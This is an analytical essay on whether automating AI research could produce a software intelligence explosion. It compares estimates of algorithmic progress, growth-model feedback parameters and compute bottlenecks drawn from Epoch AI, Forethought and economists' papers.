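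The estimate depends mainly on k. Taken separately, the three Llama generations imply yearly gains of about 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The central estimate rises to 9-fold if the researchers follow the developers with the best methods instead of those with the most capable models. Better methods contribute about 0.3 of the 0.55 units gained each year, a little over half, which matches the split between methods and compute that AI 2027 assumed.

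Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Anthropic keeps its own version. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year. One recent year of capability progress therefore equals 2.3 years at the slower rate, so a pace 52 times the slower rate is only 22 times the recent one.

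Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds a similar change in three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers during training, so progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. The exception was WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

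An index could give early warning of a further speed-up. In simulations by Ho, Denain and colleagues, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that had no acceleration, so a company would need other evidence before acting on a warning.

### What the estimates count

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Much of the recent improvement has come from later stages, which include reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for good answers. Epoch AI's collection of estimates includes a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests. Companies publish too little about compute in the later stages for anyone to measure a reliable trend. The MIRI and index estimates are higher partly because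 they use benchmark scores, which reflect some of these gains.

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. A comparison based on training compute includes their better scores but leaves out this extra compute. Scher considers its cost fairly small beside the budgets of many malicious actors, but it matters more for a company that wants to run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers.

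Estimates also differ in how they treat distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude models that they know learned from a larger one, although developers often don't disclose this. Scher includes them because future developers will also distill existing models. Including them makes sense for measuring catch-up progress, but a company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

Benchmarks also bias estimates of algorithmic progress upward, because developers train newer models with current tests in mind. They could not have prepared a 2023 model for a test of tool use that did not yet exist, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from training for the test. Ho expects the true rate to be only slightly lower than the measured one, because models carry over much of what they learn to other tasks.

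The cost of running a model is a separate quantity. Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms. This is close to the threefold estimate for pretraining, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating the match as confirmation, arguing that the fall in running costs comes mostly from distillation.

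Running costs still matter for an intelligence explosion, because they determine how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore gives the running-cost estimate half the weight in an average of four measures, which comes to about 2.5-fold a year. In Tadepalli's model, uncertainty about this rate contributes more to the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs than all the other inputs combined.

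### How much progress a "year" contains

A year of algorithmic progress is 0.48 orders of magnitude if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 1.78 if it grows 60-fold. The last column of the table shows how many years of progress a tenfold gain in efficiency represents under each estimate.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Halving time | Years in a tenfold gain |
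|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 0.20 | 18 months | 5.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1× | 0.32 | 11 months | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 0.43 | 8.4 months | 2.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capabilities index, frontier models | 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 1.3 |
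| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | All stages of training | 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 1.0 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1.2 | 3 months | 0.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.78 | 2 months | 0.56 |

Suppose a company's AI researchers achieve a tenfold gain in one week. At the usual baseline of threefold per year, that is 2.1 years of progress, twice the pace AI 2027 gives for September 2027. At the baseline of 60-fold per year, the same gain is about half a year of progress.

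Mixing measures can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. If catch-up progress continues at 60-fold a year and someone compares it with the threefold pretraining baseline, they will get a progress multiplier of 3.7. Anthropic's threshold works out to an algorithmic multiplier of about 3, so the mismatch alone would make progress appear to cross it.

The estimates for frontier models are the most suitable baseline for an intelligence explosion, and they suggest algorithmic progress of between threefold and tenfold a year. Threefold is about half an order of magnitude and tenfold is a full one, so the amount of progress in a "year" still varies by a factor of two. Forecasting in orders of magnitude per week avoids this problem.

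The choice of baseline also affects how long an explosion could last. AI 2027's example allowed for five to ten more halvings of training cost before researchers reach hard limits. Ten halvings equal 6.3 years of progress if the baseline is a threefold reduction per year, but only 1.7 years if it is 60-fold. At a year of progress per week, those ten halvings would take more than six weeks with the threefold baseline and less than two with the 60-fold one.

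## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Records of past AI models describe progress made by people, who had more colleagues and more chips each year. To estimate what would happen once AI systems did the research, forecasters use a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. It explains why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century even though the number of researchers grew exponentially. In Jones's model, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so steady growth takes more and more researchers. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research drives growth from within the economy, but growth lasts only while a rising population supplies more researchers.

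### The growth equation

Applied to AI, the model has one central equation:

- growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, and R is the research effort spent improving it. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's results and have to coordinate, an effect called "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the pace by about 52%. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the pace by about 29% if effort stays the same.

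While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R depends on A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If R grows in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

- growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Better software now speeds up progress through λ and slows it through β. Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1. If r equals 1, software doubles at regular intervals. If r is below 1, software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

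Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in Forethought's March 2025 paper on a software intelligence explosion. They imagine a laboratory that measures progress in papers and starts with one AI researcher, who writes a paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second needs 6 papers and the third 18. The workforce only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. Progress keeps slowing, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6.

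If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The first doubling takes 2 months, the second takes 1.5, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The intervals add up to eight months, so software would become infinitely good in month eight if the pattern never broke. Forecasters who use such models expect physical limits or some other obstacle to break it first.

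### Estimating r from human research

The ratio r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This definition does not depend on automation, so researchers can estimate r from the past, when people did the work. If progress has been steady while research effort grew, the added effort must have offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements, and r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

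The best data come from computer vision. Epoch AI compared the efficiency of training image recognition systems, which doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, with growth in the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's central estimates for four less relevant fields:

- 0.8 for computer chess
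- 1.1 for linear programming
- 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems

For language models, the systems most likely to do the research, they had only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch, which suggested that r was at least as high as for vision. They also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while programming employment and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4.

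Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, mainly because these figures leave out gains in capability and improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which automated researchers in this scenario would not have.

Five months later, Davidson and Houlden estimated a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from the figure for computer vision and adjusted it five times.

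| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.4 |
| Double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Raise it for improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Lower it because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Lower it because researchers get no larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Lower it because returns will have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

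The result is close to the starting point only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. Each correction rests on little evidence. The doubling for capability is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. For the hardware correction, Davidson and Houlden compared two studies of the same image recognition task. Efficiency doubled every 16 months in the study that held performance fixed and every nine months in Epoch's, so they multiplied r by 9/16. For the last correction, they assumed that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, and that by 2030 developers will have covered about 30% of the distance to those limits.

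Removing the doubling for capability, while keeping the other steps in proportion, would lower the median to about 0.6. Removing only the hardware correction would raise it to about 2.1. But that correction may be too small. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that developers who stayed at a small scale made only about 37% as much progress, on a logarithmic scale, as those who kept scaling up. Using 37% instead of 9/16 would lower the median to about 0.8.

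The evidence does not establish whether r is above 1. It comes mostly from one decade of one field and uses headcount as a proxy for research effort, and Epoch's range for that field includes values above and below 1. Davidson and Houlden spread their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, which implies about a 58% chance that r is above 1.

### From 10 times the normal pace to 52

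Suppose that automation has raised the progress multiplier to 10, and the question is how much better software must become before it reaches 52, a year of algorithmic progress per week. The pace has to rise 5.2-fold. It grows as A^(λ − β), and λ − β can also be written as λ × (1 − 1/r), so:

- orders of magnitude of software needed = log₁₀ 5.2 / (λ × (1 − 1/r))

If λ is 0.6, then r = 1.2 gives β = 0.5 and an exponent λ − β of only 0.1. To raise the multiplier from 10 to 52, software then has to improve by a factor of 5.2¹⁰, or about 14 million (roughly 7 orders of magnitude). At r = 3, the exponent is 0.4, and a 62-fold improvement (1.8 orders of magnitude) is enough. At r = 0.7, the multiplier never reaches 52, and it falls to about 5.5 by the time software has improved tenfold.

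The value of λ matters as much as that of r, and there is even less evidence about it. Eth and Davidson ignored stepping on toes in their projections, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 and say that they know of no good evidence about it. Their model applies this exponent to research effort, which combines the labour of AI researchers with compute for experiments, each with a weight of one half. With the chips fixed, doubling the labour multiplies research effort only by the square root of 2. The exponent on labour is therefore half of 0.6, or 0.3, which doubles the required gains.

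| r | Software gain needed, exponent 0.6 | Time taken | Software gain needed, exponent 0.3 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | never reaches 52 | – | never reaches 52 | – |
| 1.2 | 7.2 orders of magnitude | 15 weeks | 14.3 orders of magnitude | 30 weeks |
| 2 | 2.4 | 5 weeks | 4.8 | 10 weeks |
| 3 | 1.8 | 4 weeks | 3.6 | 8 weeks |

The times are based on Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software normally doubles every three months. This is faster than the historical estimates of training efficiency because they count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. At this rate, software improves 16-fold in a normal year, so the 7.2 orders of magnitude in the table equal about six normal years of progress.

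All of these figures are for a constant r, but r should fall as software nears its limits. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software can double 44 more times after full automation, or about 13 orders of magnitude, which is less than the 14.3 needed at r = 1.2. The acceleration stops long before software reaches that limit, because r falls from 1.2 to below 1 after about seven doublings. By then the pace has risen by less than 20%, so a company that started at a multiplier of 10 would peak at about 12. For that company to reach 52, r would have to start at about 2.1, with the other values at their medians.

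An r slightly above 1 is therefore not enough to reach a year of algorithmic progress per week, even though it counts as an explosion under the equation. Unless r is well above the median estimate, most of the speed has to come from the initial jump, when a company first replaces its human researchers with a much larger and faster AI workforce.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

AI already does part of the research, so economists can try to measure how strongly the loop feeds back today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in staff or chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and keep the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that would reach infinity in finite time. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

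- The return to research, which is λ/β. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, so they set it at 1.
- The capability gained from better algorithms. A doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The research effort gained from each point of capability, for which they found almost no direct evidence.

Progress accelerates if the product is above 1. With the first two values fixed, this requires each point on the index to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. At 15%, the gains compound over 4.5 points to roughly double research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then provides the extra effort needed for the next one, and the pace stays constant.

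Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's actual strength from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that they got about four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. A strength of 1 would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same period.

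The true figure is probably lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the staff's estimate very likely too high, and people's labour is only one input to research, so a fourfold gain for engineers raises research effort less than fourfold. The return of 1 rests on older data and may also be out of date. OpenAI's use of AI for internal coding has since grown so quickly that total research effort may be rising much faster than threefold a year. If so, the return has fallen unless efficiency growth has sped up to match.

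The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses the same model but is more sceptical. He argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength today at 0.1 to 0.2. If the return to research is 1 and a doubling of efficiency is worth 4.5 points, each point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%. Research effort would then have grown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues considered, compared with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves.

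Davidson and Houlden's median r breaks down into similar parts. They count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of AI labour. Labour has a weight of one half, so this doubles research effort. Their return to research, measured in training efficiency, is then 1.2.

| Estimate | Return to research | Doublings of research effort per doubling of training efficiency | Strength of the loop |
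|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, after full automation | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, from the fourfold gain | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Naam, if the return is 1 | 1 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.1–0.2 |

Forethought's researchers and the economists largely agree on how quickly ideas get harder to find, but they differ on how much research effort better software supplies (the middle column). Davidson and Houlden assume that AI does all the research, so every improvement in software adds to the whole workforce. The other two estimates describe a period when people still did much of the work, and their available time limited how much better AI could add. So a loop strength of 0.15 today is compatible with an r of 1.2 after full automation.

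This weakens Naam's argument as a forecast, because Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away. The argument is much stronger as a description of the present. It also gives a reason to doubt that the loop can bring about full automation without years of further growth in staff and chips.

### Whether the loop is getting stronger

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they expect the value of each point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last nine points, each would have been worth slightly more than 15%, and the loop would already have reached the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers describe the paper's calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out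 a long and rapid acceleration. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

The loop may also weaken as AI systems use up the easiest improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. A robot that can reach only the low branches makes the harvest much faster at first, then has little left to pick. A company that measured the loop while easy improvements remained would overestimate how long the acceleration could last.

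Uneven AI skills could have a similar effect. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", with the largest gains where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked. They also think it plausible that AI will accelerate in narrow skills, such as coding and mathematics, well before it does in the rest of the economy.

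The November 2026 essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the blog that published Naam's essay, summarises the wider debate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a growth model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out, since growth in the equation can accelerate for any positive β smaller than λ. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem within three years. On that view, a huge supply of persistent labour can make many easy discoveries that people have missed, and today's loop strength is a poor guide to next year's.

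Data could be another constraint, since much past progress came from better training text. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that a data shortage would slow an explosion but probably not stop progress from accelerating.

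All the calculations so far hold compute fixed, which leaves out a slower loop through the economy. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe how abundant AI could speed up other technologies and the production of goods and services. A richer economy or AI company can then buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the strength of the software loop, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. The economic loop might take years to have much effect, though, because companies first have to sell the products and build the data centres.

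### More copies and smarter copies

In the simplest version of the growth equation, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not their ability. This leaves out the effect of greater ability on research. A thousand competent physicists could not replace one Einstein, and a superhuman researcher might make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could.

Davidson and Houlden try to account for intelligence by converting it into an equivalent number of copies. If a more capable model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as a doubling of software. The conversion only has to hold for one small improvement at a time, so it can work even if no crowd could ever match a genius. If a slightly better researcher is worth two of the previous kind, and each further step in ability speeds up research by the same proportion, the equation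 can describe the whole sequence, even when the equivalent number of copies becomes absurdly large.

The weak point is the assumption that each further step adds as much as the last. The evidence comes from small experiments and from differences among people, and nobody has data on researchers more capable than any human. Such researchers might see easy improvements that everyone before them had missed, which would make r larger than the historical estimates. Or extra intelligence might add little when progress is limited by waiting for experiments to finish. The conversion also doubles the median r, which would otherwise be about 0.6, so an error here could reverse the conclusion about whether progress accelerates at all.

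The predicted growth also depends on the form of the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but growth still accelerates only if r exceeds 1. If this exponent is constant and above 1, software reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper shows that this result comes from assuming a power law. If each AI researcher's productivity instead rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, growth is still faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

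Growth can become vertical only if the time each generation of AI takes to build the next shrinks towards zero. If training runs, for instance, put a minimum on that time, progress can still be extremely fast. A company that needed a month for each generation could make a year of algorithmic progress per week, but each new model would have to bring more than four years of progress.

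## How computing power limits the gain from faster researchers

The growth equation takes research effort as its input, but AI tools speed up particular tasks, such as writing code. Converting a task's speed-up into a progress multiplier takes several steps, and most of the speed-up is usually lost.

### From a faster task to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the week writing code and 40% on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The old week's work now takes 6% + 40% = 46% of a week, so the researcher gets about 2.2 times as much done. Infinitely fast coding would raise that only to 2.5, because the other 40% takes as long as before. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then:

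- researcher uplift = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The formula assumes that projects always need the same mix of tasks. Researchers can gain more by choosing projects that involve a lot of coding, or less if they spend the saved time on low-value code.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, and faster coding doesn't supply any. With Davidson and Houlden's equal weights for labour and experiment compute, an uplift of 2.2 multiplies research effort by only about 1.5, the square root of 2.2. Raising that to the power of 0.6, their adjustment for duplicated work, reduces the gain in progress to a factor of about 1.3.

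| Stage | Times the normal rate |
|---|---|
| Coding speed | 10 |
| Researcher uplift | 2.2 |
| Research effort, with the same chips | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 |
| Overall AI progress, if compute grows as usual | 1.1 |

In the same model, a year of algorithmic progress per week (a progress multiplier of 52) would require about 500,000 times as much research labour if the number of chips stayed fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much research labour AI could supply to a company. OpenAI can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a task that takes a person a working day. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, that is equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's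 models.

For a company with 2,000 human researchers, this would be a 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold increase in labour. In the model, that increase makes progress 8 to 32 times faster, or a year of progress every 12 to 46 days. Reaching a year of progress per week would still require better or more efficient AI researchers.

### The ceiling when compute is fixed

Davidson and Houlden's equal-weight model has no upper limit, because enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. Economists use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, for cases where it might not:

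- Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). This is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The equal-weight model has ρ = 0 and σ = 1.

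If ρ is negative, scarce compute eventually stops progress from speeding up. With K = 1 and α = ½, the term L^ρ shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, which leaves Y = (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(1/|ρ|). At ρ = −0.5, even infinitely many superintelligent researchers could make progress only four times as fast. The table ignores duplicated work.

| ρ | Elasticity σ | Pace with 1,000× labour | Pace with 100,000× labour | Ceiling |
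|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.175 | 0.85 | 12 | 26 | 52 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 316 | none |

Even with infinite labour, a year of algorithmic progress per week therefore requires |ρ| to be below about 0.175, or σ above about 0.85. With 100,000 times as much labour as today, |ρ| has to be below about 0.12. If duplicated work reduces the gain as Davidson and Houlden assume, |ρ| has to be below about 0.105 even with infinite labour.

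The ceiling also depends heavily on α, the weight on compute. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if compute and labour have equal weight, about 8 if compute has a weight of two thirds, and 243 if it has a weight of one third. Equal weights are a rough guess, based on how hard AI companies compete for both researchers and chips.

A ceiling on the pace of progress has little effect early on if ρ is close to zero, but it can invalidate forecasts that leave it out. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation, if returns to research stay at past levels and no other bottleneck appears. But at ρ = −0.4, a tenfold pace is impossible. Tadepalli's model of efficiency and capability also leaves out the limit set by computing power for experiments.

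### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the companies bought far more compute per employee, as expected if they can easily replace researchers with compute. Across 27 yearly observations, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee. That makes σ about 2.6, well above the level at which a ceiling disappears.

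Raw compute may be the wrong measure, though. If researchers can only judge an idea by testing it near the size of the largest models, they need frontier experiments, which have come to take more compute as models have grown. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated σ using research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, and got −0.10. In theory this elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

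The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of frontier experiments is constant by assumption. The near-zero estimate reflects how headcount moved with prices when training compute is held constant, and it contains no independent information about experiments. The high estimate fell from 2.6 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 325, but a value two standard errors lower implies a ceiling under 5, and a value two standard errors higher implies no ceiling.

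Under the growth equation, an elasticity below 1 rules out endless acceleration unless ideas become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Algorithmic progress could still reach a year per week for a limited time if the ceiling on the speedup is above 52.

### Why AI research may be less constrained than a factory

Sceptics often borrow a value of ρ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7, or ρ at about −0.4, which limits progress to about six times its normal pace. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson says economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which limit progress to between about 2 and 100 times its normal pace. He expects ρ in AI research to lie between −0.2 and 0.

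One of Davidson's reasons is that the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two in the economic studies, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of ρ are also higher in studies over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. That takes years in a factory, but AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their own work in weeks.

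Studies of manufacturing also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that making every researcher as good as a company's best would speed up progress sixfold. This is slightly above the manufacturing ceiling and requires no superhuman ability. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but anyone who accepts the manufacturing ceiling must believe that a company made up of the best human researchers could not exceed it, however many it had.

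Davidson also argues that compute is a poor measure of how many experiments researchers can run. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version cancels this gain, because better algorithms improve the frontier model in the same proportion. Davidson replies that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

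This is good evidence that progress does not strictly require experiments at frontier scale. It is weaker evidence about progress on fixed hardware, because researchers' total compute grew every year, which let them run larger tests even as the gap between those tests and the frontier widened.

Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year and without more hardware. If algorithms normally improve effective compute threefold a year, that gain equals about ten and a half years of algorithmic progress, or an average multiplier of about 10 on the normal pace. Progress could therefore meet this definition while staying far below a year per week, which would be a multiplier of about 52.

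### Automating most of the tasks is not enough

The CES formula treats research labour as a single input that AI can supply in full. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for tasks that AI can't do. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth model the previous section used.) He divides research into many tasks, which people or machines perform, and combines them using a parameter θ that works like ρ. An earlier study he co-wrote puts θ at about −1 for the median scientific field.

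At θ = −1, if machines become infinitely productive at everything they do, the pace of progress rises by:

- 1 / (share of human tasks that people still do × labour's original share of spending)²

Extending AI to more tasks speeds up research more than making it much better at a few. If two thirds of spending goes to labour, superintelligent AI that takes over no new tasks raises the pace only 2.25-fold. Taking over a quarter of the tasks humans still do raises it 4-fold, taking over about 79% raises it 52-fold, and taking over 90% raises it 225-fold.

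In Jones's calculation, a laboratory can use its savings on labour to buy more machines, and all its machines, including experimental equipment, become infinitely productive. An AI company with a fixed number of chips can't do that. If experiments account for a third of its research spending and run no faster, then at θ = −1 even making everything else infinitely fast only triples the pace of research.

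But −1 is probably too pessimistic for AI research. The study behind it measured how results vary with the people on a team. Jones expects very large gains in fields where nearly every task is cognitive, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research involves both software design and large experiments.

### Inventions that work only at large scale

How much compute AI researchers need depends on whether small experiments can identify the best ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the most valuable past inventions would have been hard to recognise that way. It draws on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which calls an invention compute-independent if it helps at every scale, and compute-dependent if it offers little benefit, or even does harm, until models are large.

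Sanderson and colleagues count these as compute-dependent, with rough estimates of how much training compute each saves:

- the transformer, 20-fold to 50-fold
- mixture-of-experts designs, about 7-fold
- sparse attention, which lets each word draw on only some of the earlier words, about 5-fold to 7-fold

Three compute-independent improvements, including layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range), together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 in tests on small models. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and caught up with the standard design only as the models grew.

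Josephson suggests that compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, a figure that seems to come from comparing the sizes of the multipliers. Efficiency gains multiply, so a logarithmic scale is fairer, and on that scale the figures above give about 85%. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar share, 88%, using a different method. Neither analysis covers the later stages of training.

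If hardware stayed fixed, old inventions such as the transformer would stop becoming more valuable. New inventions could still help immediately, because a leading company already trains at a large scale, but they would be hard to find. For example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, appeared in 2019. Researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was plentiful, so its value was not obvious until models grew.

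If a frontier training run occupies all of a company's chips for 100 days, then in one week the same chips could run seven experiments at 1% of that size, or 70 at 0.1%, with nothing left over for training or for running the AI researchers. To make a year of progress per week, researchers would have to learn as much from those experiments as they once did from a year of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat experiments, running AI researchers and training as separate uses of compute, and a shortage of compute for any of them can weaken the feedback loop.

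AI researchers could get more from each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, choosing better ideas, stopping failed runs early and using smaller tests. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Predicting how a known design will improve is easier than choosing between new ones, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small tests can sometimes help with that choice too. The researchers detected the transformer's widening lead using only models with fewer than 30 million parameters. However, they knew in advance which design to examine, and someone testing a thousand new ideas would not.

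For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, learning from experiments a thousandth the size of the frontier model multiplies the number of useful experiments by a thousand. If that fraction then stays the same, so does the number of useful experiments, however many AI researchers the company adds.

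Josephson replies to Davidson that leading companies can now use hundreds of advanced chips for a "small" experiment, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains. If so, a company that automates its research will already have enough compute to find some large improvements. DeepSeek offers some support for this, having trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's similarly capable Llama 3.1-405B. But DeepSeek's most important methods were compute-dependent, and 2.8 million chip-hours is small only by the standards of the largest companies.

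### How a year of progress could arrive in a week

Training the largest models takes three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Researchers could still make a year of algorithmic progress in a week, meaning they would know how to reach a given performance with a third of the compute, but no large model would yet use the new methods. If a company began a 13-week training run while its methods were improving at a year per week, the finished model would be 13 years of progress out of date.

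The delay also weakens the feedback loop. Until the training run ends, the old model does the research, so the company can't use a smarter model to increase the pace. It can only run the old model more efficiently or improve the tools around it.

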